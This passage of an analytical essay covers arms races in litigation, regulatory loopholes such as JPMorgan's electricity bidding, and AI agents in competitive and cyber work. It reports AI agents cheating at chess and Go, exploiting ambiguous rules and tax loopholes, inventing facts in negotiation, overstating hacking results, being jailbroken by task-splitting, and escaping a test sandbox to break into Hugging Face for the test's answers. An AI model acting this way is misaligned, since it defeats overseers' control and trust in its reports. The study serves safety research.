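| **Employer has a lawyer** | 71% | 45% |

Hiring a lawyer improves a party's odds by more than 20 percentage points, whatever the other side does. If both sides hire one, the employer wins 45 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 41 per cent when neither does. If a lawyer moves the expected award by $a$ and costs $x$, both as shares of the wage bill, a party that hires alone gains $a - x$ and the other loses $a$. If both hire, each loses $x$, so this is a prisoner's dilemma whenever $a$ is greater than $x$.

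In New Jersey, $a$ was a little over 2 per cent. Ashenfelter and colleagues put the long-run value of a 1 per cent rise at perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, so for ten officers a lawyer's effect was worth $40,000 to $60,000. The union typically paid its lawyer about $5,000, and the employer paid up to $15,000. The main doubt is whether lawyers caused the difference, since they may have preferred clients with strong cases. This is less of a worry in wage disputes, because a lawyer can strengthen the case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable proposal.

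The parties took years to reach the wasteful outcome. Both sides had lawyers in 30 per cent of cases in 1978, and by the mid-1990s each side used one roughly 90 per cent of the time. In the first six years, the employers' lawyers also did something useful by persuading their clients to offer about half a percentage point more, but that effect later disappeared.

Older figures from court arbitration in Pittsburgh show how one party's decision to hire a lawyer can force the other to hire one. Plaintiffs without a lawyer won 60 per cent of what they claimed if the defendant had no lawyer either, but only 24 per cent if the defendant had one. When both sides had lawyers, plaintiffs won 65 per cent, or about 43 per cent after paying the lawyer the usual third. A plaintiff is therefore better off if neither side has a lawyer than if both do, but once the defendant hires one, she keeps more by hiring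 one too.

### Cost and delay as weapons

Hiring a lawyer is at least confined to the case. But a lawsuit also gives each party some power over the other, mainly through *discovery*, the stage before trial when each can demand documents and testimony. Discovery is useful because a patient, for example, can hardly prove a hospital's mistake without the hospital's records. But it can take months to answer a demand that someone wrote in an hour.

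Suppose a plaintiff has a 10 per cent chance of winning 100, and going to trial would cost her 5 and the defendant 30. In American courts each side normally pays its own costs, so she should accept any settlement above 5, and he should be willing to pay up to 40. If they settle at the midpoint, she gets 22.5 for a claim with an expected value of 10. Now suppose she threatens a further round of document requests that would cost her 2 and him 20. Her minimum falls to 3 and his maximum rises to 60. The midpoint rises to 31.5, so the threat gains her 9 even if the documents contain nothing of interest.

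Delay can instead favor the richer party. A rich defendant loses little by dragging out a case for three years, while a plaintiff who is behind on her rent may accept 60 now rather than wait for 100.

Courts have long had rules to limit abusive litigation. Under the US federal rules, discovery must be proportional to the needs of the case, considering factors such as the amount at stake and the burden of answering. Each side can normally question up to ten witnesses before trial, and each party can send another up to 25 written questions, unless the judge allows more. A lawyer who signs a request certifies that it is not meant to harass, delay or run up costs, and a judge can make offenders pay the other side's expenses or even decide the case against them. Lawyers also have duties to the court that override the client's wishes. They may not lie to a judge or bring frivolous claims, and they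 can lose their licences if they do.

Judges can also issue *protective orders*, which typically allow the parties to use confidential documents only in that case and require them to return or destroy the documents afterwards. Such an order makes the information a party acquires nearly useless once the case is over, and Barak and Edelman expected separate grading to have the same effect on what AI systems acquire during a task. A law firm whose AI agent remembers one client's case while working on another's would need to enforce the order in software.

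All these limits depend on a judge with authority over both sides, and a judge usually steps in only when somebody complains, which costs money. Intent is hard to prove when each request looks reasonable by itself. Ordinary negotiations have no judge, though the American Bar Association's model rules still apply to lawyers who negotiate. The rules allow bluffing about the lowest price a client would accept but prohibit false statements of material fact, so a lawyer who invented past prices, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with its simulated suppliers, would probably be breaking them.

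### AI in the courts

For about two decades, roughly 11 per cent of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, involved somebody without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that the share had reached 16.8 per cent by the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise in filings by plaintiffs without lawyers, which reached 22.3 per cent of the total in that year's last quarter. Growth was strong in simple cases, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and almost absent in complex ones, such as patent disputes. A commercial detector flagged AI-written text in 1 per cent of the complaints that Shah and Levy sampled from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. This doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits as well.

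Parties and courts also produce more paperwork within each case. In the second quarter of 2025, cases with a self-represented party generated 38 per cent more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in their first 180 days than before AI, and cases with lawyers on both sides generated 23 per cent more. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are using AI too, and that an arms race between litigants could follow. Their figures can't show that one has begun, because they compare different sets of cases and don't track how one side responds to the other.

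The expense is already noticeable for the opponents. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, counted 49 per cent more employment suits by people without lawyers in 2025 than in 2024. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, an account from a defence-side firm, describes longer complaints and more motions that looked professional but were legally unsound.

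The extra text has not brought much success. In the civil rights and statutory cases that Cohen-Sasson examined, judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6 per cent of the others, and the AI-flagged complaints did not win more often. First-time filers wrote more of the flagged complaints, so the gap doesn't mean AI made complaints worse. Among all self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found roughly the same mix of outcomes as before. The contest model predicts that when effort becomes easier, litigants will put in more of it and their odds will stay the same, but an influx of new cases similar to the old ones would produce the same pattern.

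More people are getting something from the new cases. Settlements in self-represented cases rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of the defendants who settled may have owed the money, and others may have paid to avoid the cost of a defence. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes a father with no legal training who called AI "a game changer". He is suing alongside his son and has had some early success.

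Courts have mostly punished lawyers for a different fault, citing cases that an AI tool made up. In May 2025, a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 for a brief with invented citations, and that July a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case for the same reason. Invented citations are easy to check, but a long, accurate motion that mainly serves to exhaust the other side is much harder to punish. Better models will write more motions of that kind and fewer with invented cases. Meanwhile, Congress fixes the number of federal judges, who have to read whatever the parties file.

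### Settlement and repeat dealing

The best reply is that negotiation and litigation both reward agreement. In the example with the weak claim, a settlement saves the parties a combined 35 in costs, and only about one federal civil case in a hundred reaches trial. Negotiators who deal with each other regularly have another reason for restraint, since a cheated supplier may refuse the next order. A considerate negotiator can also do well for itself. NegoMate, the overall winner of Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, prepared carefully before each negotiation and reached a deal in 81 per cent of them. It ranked near the top both for creating joint value and for claiming its own share.

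These restraints are real, but a settlement reflects what each side could do to the other if talks failed, so a party may build up strength it never uses. Repeat dealing restrains only agents that care about later deals, so a short horizon would weaken that restraint.

Repeat dealing is not always enough either. New Jersey's towns and unions had to keep working together for decades, and they still came to hire lawyers almost every time. Ashenfelter and colleagues briefly mention that some employers and unions avoid this through contracts that send certain grievances to an expedited arbitration, where neither side may use a lawyer and the decision sets no precedent. Without a precedent, winning settles only that one grievance, so the parties have less to fight over. The ban on lawyers works because it binds both parties. A party that gave up its lawyer alone would be in the position of the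 Pittsburgh plaintiff who recovered 24 per cent.

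## When do competitors exploit the rules instead of competing within them?

A ban on lawyers at an arbitration hearing stops a union from bringing its lawyer, but it may not stop the union from sending an official who has a law degree. Many limits on competition have similar gaps, and a competitor can gain more from finding one than from arguing its case better.

Suppose a city pays a bonus to whichever of two firms collects more tonnes of household rubbish. A firm can try to win within the rules by planning better routes. It can use a gap in the rules by leaving the bins open in the rain, since wet rubbish weighs more and no rule mentions water. It can covertly break a rule by tampering with the scales. Or, if its district has more gardens, it can persuade the city to change the rule and count garden waste. Using a gap is a form of *regulatory arbitrage*, which means acting to gain from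 gaps in rules, or differences between them, while formally complying.

### Why contests reward the search for gaps

In a Tullock contest, each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. When two equal players compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25 in equilibrium and earns an average profit of 25, and neither can gain by adding more ordinary effort. If one player finds a loophole that makes each unit of its effort count double, its costs are effectively halved and its average profit rises to about 44. Once the rival copies the loophole, both players' profits return to 25, and the contest's sponsor is paying for worthless output.

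A fixed standard can have gaps too, but once a translator's work passes, she has no reason to look for more of them. In a contest, competitors look for a new gap each time a limit is added. If the city bans loads that are more than 20 per cent water, the firms will aim for 19 per cent. If Mosaic Finance's allegations are true, something similar happened at Eurex, where traders found packets that the exchange's message counters missed.

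### The electricity case

The American bank JPMorgan found a series of very profitable gaps in the electricity market. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale electricity markets, set out the facts in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013).

In January 2010, JPMorgan rented two gas-fired units at Huntington Beach, California. The units lost money for eight months because they cost about $45 per megawatt-hour to run at their lowest output, while electricity sold for only $30 to $35 in the day-ahead market.

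California's grid operator bought electricity in one auction a day ahead and another shortly before delivery. If it chose a plant whose bid was above the market price, it paid the plant the difference. This *make-whole payment* protected plants from losing money by running. The rules capped bids for a plant's lowest level of output at twice its estimated costs. For energy above that level, a plant could bid as low as −$30, which meant paying the operator to take its electricity.

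From September 2010, JPMorgan bid exactly at both limits.

1. A day ahead, it asked about $90 per megawatt-hour for a unit's first 91 megawatt-hours and bid −$30 for the rest. If the unit's full output were 225 megawatt-hours, the average bid would be about $19. The unit therefore looked cheap, and the operator's software chose it.
2. Shortly before delivery, JPMorgan bid slightly more than the market price. The software then usually cut the unit back to its lowest output.
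3. The operator still owed JPMorgan its full $90 for that output, and JPMorgan collected market revenue for the same energy as well.

| | One unit, 22 September 2010 | Both units, September 2010 to March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Market revenue | $71,962 | $21.9 million |
| Fuel and operating costs | $106,567 | $29.5 million |
| Result at market prices | −$34,605 | −$7.6 million |
| Make-whole payments | $159,987 | $34.6 million |
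| Profit before rent | $125,382 | $27 million |

In October 2010, JPMorgan staff sent executives a spreadsheet projecting profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018 if the strategy worked for all of the bank's Californian plants.

The grid operator asked FERC to close the gap in the rules in March 2011, but JPMorgan exploited others. It used twelve strategies in all, and began ten of them while FERC's staff were investigating. Its bidding prompted five urgent requests for rule changes in California and the Midwest.

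In one strategy, JPMorgan bid −$30 for the last hours of a day and, the next day, asked $999 for the hours from midnight to 2 a.m. The software planned one day at a time, so it had accepted the first bid before JPMorgan submitted the second. Because a power plant cannot stop instantly, the operator had to pay $999 for electricity worth about $12. The short horizon of each auction made this possible, because JPMorgan could plan across both days.

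JPMorgan broke the market's rules as well as exploiting gaps in them. It told the Midwest's grid operator that a plant with a minimum run time of four hours had to run for 20, which its own compliance staff recognised as a violation. On one occasion, this would have earned JPMorgan about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas if a human operator had not intervened.

In July 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay a penalty of $285 million and give up $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations, so no court tested FERC's finding that the bids were fraudulent. Even a settlement of this size may not deter a firm that expects to escape detection. If we treat the $125 million as the whole gain and $p$ as the chance of getting caught, the expected profit in millions of dollars is

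$$125 - 410p$$

which is positive as long as $p$ is below about 30 per cent. (This leaves out legal costs and damage to the firm's reputation.)

### When compliance is only formal

FERC's staff treated JPMorgan's bids as fraud because they made expensive electricity look cheap to the operator's software. A tax shelter, by contrast, can work without misleading anyone. The taxpayer does set up the trust or sell the asset, and the dispute is about what the law's wording covers. Banks can respond to capital rules in a similar way. The rules require them to fund a larger share of risky loans with shareholders' money, and a bank can reduce that share by repackaging its loans into a form that the rules count as safer while keeping most of the risk.

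American tax law leaves some room even for schemes that would fail in court. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) explain in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* that a taxpayer who discloses a scheme can potentially avoid penalties if it has a "reasonable basis" in the law. They call such a scheme *viable*, as opposed to *correct*. A taxpayer whose scheme is viable but incorrect keeps the money if nobody checks, and otherwise may owe little more than the original tax and interest.

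### Cheating at chess

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, in which reasoning models acting as agents altered the board instead of beating a strong chess engine. They broke the rules even though their task was short and narrow.

Many newer models also cheat at board games. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents up to an hour to win a chess or Go game from a favourable position. The instructions described a tournament for evaluating the agent's playing ability. The agents could get help from a game engine, and nothing explicitly prohibited it. Phan and colleagues counted any attempt to get such help or to alter the game directly as cheating. The table compares the results with those for mathematical research, where cheating meant opening somebody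 else's supposed proof.

| Agent | Cheating in chess and Go | Cheating in mathematical research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 75% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 98% |

On average, the agents cheated in 43 per cent of the board games and 83 per cent of the mathematical tasks, where they had no opponent to beat. The opportunities to cheat differed too much for a fair comparison, but these results don't support the idea that zero-sum tasks are especially likely to produce cheating, and difficulty may matter more.

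It is debatable whether the agents that asked for engine help broke a rule or exploited a gap in the rules. Phan and colleagues argue that an interviewer need not list every prohibited action to expect independent work. This seems right for a tournament meant to measure playing ability, but a company's instructions to its negotiating agent may leave it much less clear what is prohibited.

The wording of the task strongly affected how often agents cheated. In a separate chess test designed by Dean Valentine, the original instructions were to show that they could beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to refer to chess ability "with other players" instead. GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90 to 15 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30 per cent to zero. Each rate comes from only 20 games, but the drop for Astra is too large to be chance.

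Phan and colleagues point out that the original task was impossible to win by honest play, which left the agents unclear about what to do. The result also fits the incentives of a contest, since a player who cannot win honestly can win only through a trick. A deployer who orders an agent to beat a much stronger competitor may create the same pressure without realising it.

Simple reminders helped some models much more than others. When the instructions ended with "Don't cheat!", Astra and Fable 5.1 never cheated at chess, but Muse Spark 1.3 still cheated in 20 per cent of games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 87 per cent. Across all the tasks, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated slightly more often than the others.

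A model can acknowledge that an advantage is unfair and still take it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes competitive games in which two models could accept a secret advantage over the other players. They acknowledged its unfairness about equally often (87.5 and 90 per cent of the time), but one tended to refuse it and the other to accept. The accepting model reasoned that others might get similar advantages in future games.

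Limits built into the software look more dependable. In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game for language models, players can act only through a fixed set of orders and cannot see the game's code. An audit of 270 games by the three best models found no rule violations and no reliance on unintended software behaviour. None of the 19,925 attack orders targeted anything the model giving the order could not see. Two AI models did much of the auditing, but they also ran scripts that checked orders against the recorded state of the game. Like the chess engine that can only return legal moves, these models had little to exploit. Software cannot list every permitted move for a negotiator or a tax adviser, because they work in ordinary language.

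### Loopholes in ordinary language

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of the objects. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object, even when it had 10,000. When asked separately, it always recognised that the user wanted more than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the same loophole, but several other models did not.

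A second experiment used ambiguous tax laws. Suppose a client pays a special rate if he "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity". An unmarried New Yorker who has donated qualifies if the donation is enough by itself, but not if everyone has to live in Texas. A model that exploits the ambiguity will choose whichever reading gives him the lower rate. Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this more than the other models. All these models are now old, and the experiments gave them a goal that conflicted with the user's, but agents doing competitive work often have the same conflict with the other side.

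Finding a real tax loophole is much harder. Blair-Stanek and colleagues reconstructed 36 known American tax shelters, and each reconstruction took a legal expert at least nine hours. They gave two models from 2024 the relevant laws, the client's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working one in 11 of the 36 cases, and Claude 3.5 did so in 7.

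One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. Suppose a fund makes two opposite bets, so that one gains 100 and the other loses 100. A taxpayer owns 90 per cent of the fund when it closes the losing bet, so he reports a loss of 90. Other investors then pay in enough money to reduce his share to 10 per cent before the fund closes the winning bet, so he reports a gain of 10. The fund breaks even, but he has a net loss of 80 to deduct from his other income.

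The models were worse at recognising tax shelters that could not work. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each shelter so that it was certain to fail. Claude 4 still called 20 of the 36 viable, Gemini 2.5 called 14 and o3 called 12. A model that approves unworkable shelters this often is dangerous for an honest taxpayer, though it might suit someone who only wants a plausible argument.

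A model may also find loopholes when nobody asks for them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 32 real sets of rules as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose plans that scored well in a simulation of each set. The instructions did not mention loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, the system patched the rules to ban it, and the search continued.

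The model found 61 per cent of the loopholes that regulators later closed. For airline tickets, a single plan matched nine of the ten known loopholes, including booking a cheaper flight to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover.

Training explains only part of this result. Without training, the same model found 54 per cent of the loopholes in the same number of attempts. In versions of the task set in invented worlds, it did better untrained (61 per cent) than trained (52 per cent). The real loopholes were public, so the model may have already encountered some of them, although its success in the invented worlds suggests it did not rely on memory alone.

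Liu and colleagues continued patching five sets of rules for 100 rounds. The highest scores mostly came early, which suggests that patching removed the most profitable exploits. But new loopholes kept appearing, and later plans often reused an old mechanism while complying with the wording of the patch meant to block it. JPMorgan behaved similarly as grid operators closed one gap after another.

Models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked them directly for loopholes, but almost never refused when asked to maximise a score. When the trained model reviewed its own loopholes, it flagged only 37 per cent as exploitative. A deployer who asks only for the best result may therefore get a loophole without wanting one or noticing it. The experiment was a simulation in which another language model judged the matches, so we cannot infer from it how often this happens in practice.

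### Can rule-makers search first?

The same search can help the people who write the rules. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 shelters with researchers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, but published only five. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), translate tax law into a formal language so that planning software can look for profitable sequences of actions before taxpayers find them. The translation takes a lot of work, which limits how much law the method can cover.

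A rule-maker can close a gap in the rules before anyone has built a business on it, but it has to find nearly all the valuable gaps, while a competitor needs only one. If a law has five gaps and a search has an independent 61 per cent chance of finding each, the search will find all five only about 8 per cent of the time.

There is little public evidence so far of firms using AI to invent tax shelters, but advisers keep such plans secret. The visible problems in 2026 are more mundane. *AI is creating a new class of tax liability* (Farris, 2026) reports that accountants now have to talk clients out of tax advice that AI made up. *Indicator deep dive* (Michel, 2026) reports that mandatory reporting of tax avoidance schemes is in decline, which makes it harder for authorities to learn what advisers have found. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS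 has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

AI also makes it easier to try to change a rule. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* that the IRS and the Treasury are overwhelmed by public comments, many written by AI. Some of these may help officials find gaps in the proposed rules. But officials have to read the comments, just as researchers have to review the many grant proposals, and an interested party can now produce a hundred objections with little more effort than one.

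### Precise rules and broad standards

Another defence is to write fewer precise rules. A speed limit of 60 is a rule, while a duty to drive safely is a *standard*, which someone has to apply to the facts of each case. A driver who does 59 in thick fog obeys the speed limit but breaches the duty.

The US Congress chose a broad standard for electricity in 2005, after the energy company Enron had exploited California's market. It gave FERC authority to prohibit manipulation, and the resulting rule bans any scheme that operates as a fraud on the market. FERC has argued that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive" and that a regulator with only a list would always be responding to past misconduct. The JPMorgan case supports this argument. FERC's staff found that all twelve strategies were manipulative, but the order identifies a breach of a specific bidding rule only in the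 false run times. Many countries have a similar standard in tax law, a *general anti-avoidance rule*, which lets the authorities disregard a scheme whose main purpose is to avoid tax.

Standards make the law less certain. An honest power plant owner may have a good reason for an unusual bid but not know in advance whether the regulator will call it manipulation. Some owners will pay for legal advice, and others will give up bids that would have been good for everyone. Standards also give officials more power, which they can use unfairly. So it makes sense to keep precise rules for ordinary conduct and use a standard as a backstop.

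A deployer can give an AI agent a standard too, and "Don't cheat!" is about as broad as a standard can be. Across the ten categories Phan and colleagues tested, that instruction lowered GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score from 47 to 3 per cent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75 to 59 per cent. Even the older models Choi and colleagues tested could usually tell what a user meant, so the remaining problem probably has less to do with whether a model understands than with whether it acts on what it understands.

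Someone also has to judge whether the agent has kept to the standard. Almost three years passed between JPMorgan's first suspicious bid and the settlement, but an agent can try a new strategy every day.

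## Whose power seeking is it in intelligence and cyber operations?

An agent that prepares a company's accounts doesn't need its colleagues' passwords, so if it collects them, an overseer can treat that as a warning without knowing the agent's reasoning. Collecting passwords is much weaker evidence of a problem when the agent works for an intelligence service, because somebody may have told it to.

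In espionage and hacking, access and control are the product, whereas in a negotiation or a lawsuit they help to produce something else, such as a better price. The job is to get into a rival's systems, stay there (which security specialists call *persistence*) and keep the rival from noticing. AI safety researchers worry about agents doing the same things on their own initiative.

An outside observer may be unable to tell whether an agent is seeking power on its principal's orders or on its own initiative. Suppose an officer orders an agent to copy a ministry's emails, and the agent also takes over the ministry's backup server. It may have done so because the emails were stored there, because the officer had told it to secure a way back in, or because it expected the server to be useful in later tasks. The server's records would be the same in each case, so a test that flags unusual acquisitions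 cannot show whether the agent exceeded its orders.

A better test is whether the agent would give up the server if the officer told it to, and whether it hid anything from the officer. Spying requires hiding from the target, but an agent that hides things from its own side is probably doing something nobody ordered.

### What people decide and what the agent decides

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of how people and an AI system divide the work of an intrusion. In September 2025, Anthropic found that a group it considers Chinese state-sponsored was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical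 work.

The table sets out the usual stages of an intrusion and who decided what in this one.

| Stage | What people decided | What Claude decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Which organisations to attack | Nothing |
| Reconnaissance | When to begin | Which systems to examine |
| Getting in | Whether to go ahead | Which weakness to use |
| Spreading through the network | Whether to use stolen passwords | Which systems to try them on |
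| Collecting information | What to take away and keep | Where to look and what seemed valuable |
| Keeping access | Whether to hand it to other teams | How to get back in, in at least one case |

People approved the important steps, but quickly. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on the review, which is enough time to approve the goal but hardly enough to examine the methods.

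In another example, Claude extracted data from a company's database and created a hidden account that the attackers could use to return. Anthropic lists creating the account among the steps Claude took autonomously, but does not say whether the operators had instructed it to create one. So even the developer's report of an intrusion may not establish who decided to keep access.

The operators overcame Claude's training against harmful behaviour partly by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone, and kept track of the whole. Barak and Edelman hoped that short, separate tasks would give an AI system little reason to seek power. In this operation, dividing the work that way kept Claude from detecting that it was helping the operators seek power.

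Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Access held for a future crisis

States want access to other people's computers even when they have no immediate use for it. US Cyber Command, the American military's organisation for cyber operations, began in 2010 with the job of defending the Defense Department's networks. Ten years later its commander, General Paul Nakasone, argued that this defence "requires executing operations outside our military networks", according to FCW's *Cyber Command takes the fight abroad* (2020). He called the strategy *persistent engagement*, which means confronting adversaries in cyberspace repeatedly rather than waiting for them to attack. He denied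 that the strategy would lead to all-out war, but under it even a defensive mission can give a state reason to gain access to somebody else's computers.

A state can also gain access to a rival's systems before a conflict, which is known as *pre-positioning*. In February 2024, the US Transportation Security Administration said that Chinese cyber activity had shifted from espionage to pre-positioning for possible attacks on critical infrastructure (TSA, 2024). Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory* reports signs that the group involved, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. The United States is inferring what the group meant to do with that access, and China denies involvement.

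One foothold is not enough for lasting access. If, for illustration, defenders have a 3 per cent chance of finding a foothold each month, it has only about a 16 per cent chance of lasting five years. A state that wants to be 90 per cent sure of having at least one left by then needs 14, assuming that defenders find each one independently. It could also improve its odds by hiding each one better. Any steady risk of discovery therefore gives a state reason to seek both more access and more concealment.

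An agent may gain a foothold in an afternoon, while its principal plans to use that foothold in a crisis years away. Limiting the length of the agent's task therefore does very little to limit how much access the principal accumulates.

Private companies may soon become principals too. The American cyber strategy of March 2026 promises them incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026).

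### What has happened since 2025

The way of working that Anthropic described in 2025 has spread beyond well-funded states. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found it in every class of attacker the company investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, down to a single activist. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts it had banned by March 2026 and concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they orchestrated AI systems rather than by their technical skill.

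One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer did. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations, and its agents kept looking for new vulnerabilities while their owners were away. In general, though, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

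Some criminals also stole their victims' access to AI services and used it to run further attacks. Anthropic notes that stolen access has resale value, provides computing power at someone else's expense and makes the attack look like the victim's activity. Such access would help with almost any later attack, so acquiring it is a good example of a convergent subgoal. As far as anyone knows, though, people made the decision to pursue it.

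At least two attacks have been described as the first to run without human help. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported an Israeli firm's claim about an attack on Taiwan's government. In November, Google made a similar claim about Russian-speaking hackers whose victims included French media and education websites (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The hackers' system studied newly published security updates, worked out which flaws they fixed, and wrote and carried out attacks. It was fast but left plenty of evidence. The hackers also had a script that removed other attackers' footholds, so they were competing with those attackers as well as the defenders.

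Google judged that no human took part in any stage of that intrusion, but people had still built the system and started it. "Autonomous" here means that nobody supervised the steps, not that the AI itself decided to pursue intrusions.

Approval can also come long before the action it covers. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, describes an operator who sent instructions from a phone to an agent that could run certain potentially destructive commands without asking again. If the agent wiped a server at night, the operator would have authorised that kind of act but might not know it had happened.

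In December, The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used an AI-driven tool to get into American agencies' systems, including classified ones. The article is weak evidence about how autonomously the AI acted, because "AI tool" can mean anything from a program that drafts emails to an agent that runs the whole operation.

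### Does AI help the attacker or the defender more?

How much access attackers can gain also depends on how defenders use AI. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models the two sides' investments as a version of the Tullock contest. The chance of a successful breach is

$$q = \frac{q_0 h}{q_0 h + (1-q_0)(1+\delta d s)}$$

Here $q_0$ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, and $h$ is the factor by which AI multiplies the attacker's strength. The defender deploys an amount $d$ of AI. The protection this gives depends on how much the defender can observe ($s$) and how effective its AI is ($\delta$).

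Suppose the chance starts at 20 per cent. If AI doubles the attacker's strength, it rises to 33 per cent. If the defender then deploys enough AI to make $\delta d s$ equal to 1, it falls back to 20 per cent. But an attacker can also use AI to learn how to evade the defender's systems. If this halves the systems' effectiveness, the chance rises to 25 per cent.

Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the *adversarial discount*. It makes AI more valuable to an attacker when the defender has more AI to evade. The Russian group that kept rebuilding its software is an example, since each new detection tool gave the group's agents something new to work around.

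The *arms-race ratio* compares how much one more unit of AI helps the attacker with how much one more unit helps the defender. When neither side has yet invested, it is

$$R_0 = \frac{\alpha N^\rho}{\delta_0 s\,(1+\gamma(N-1))}$$

Defence gains more from AI if the ratio is below 1. The attacker's AI has an initial potency of $\alpha$, and the defender's has an initial effectiveness of $\delta_0$. $N$ is the number of *attack surfaces* (separate ways in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts). The exponent $\rho$ measures how thinly the defender's attention spreads as that number grows, and $\gamma$ measures how far a warning on one surface helps the defender spot trouble on another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

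The table shows the ratio when $\alpha = 1$, $\delta_0 s = 2$ and $\rho = 1$.

| Attack surfaces | Use of warnings across surfaces | Arms-race ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not applicable | 0.5 |
| 10 | None ($\gamma = 0$) | 5 |
| 10 | Half ($\gamma = 0.5$) | 0.91 |
| 10 | Full ($\gamma = 1$) | 0.5 |

If a defender has ten attack surfaces and doesn't combine the warnings from them, one more unit of AI helps the attacker five times as much as the defender. Making full use of the warnings cancels the attacker's advantage from having ten ways in. Bono therefore expects defenders to gain more from combining information than from buying stronger tools. Any advantage defenders start with can still shrink, because their investment gives attackers more to evade, which raises the attacker's gain from more AI relative to the defender's.

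Even when the ratio is below 1, an attacker with much cheaper AI may still have the advantage, because the ratio compares units of AI, not dollars. Bono also assumes that all surfaces are alike and leaves out the cost of connecting the warnings. The proof that the two sides settle on a single level of investment excludes defences that attackers can wear down very quickly.

The model has one defender, so it cannot directly show what happens among many. Bono argues by analogy that companies spend too much on private protection, which partly diverts attackers to someone else, and too little on sharing warnings, which helps everyone. This seems plausible. It suggests that some of the race is avoidable, since shared warnings improve defence without anyone breaking into another network.

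The model also applies poorly to attacks through a supplier. In one of Anthropic's criminal cases, attackers broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Warnings shared among the customers could not have stopped the original break-in, though they might have limited the damage. Two other omissions matter more for states. The model treats a breach as a single event, so it leaves out footholds that an attacker keeps for five years, and its defender never breaks into the attacker's network, though persistent engagement may require it. The model also assumes that the agents on both sides do only what their principals want.

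### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing their hacking skill in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped and looked for the test's answers, which they thought Hugging Face might have. They gained administrator-level control of one group of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this.

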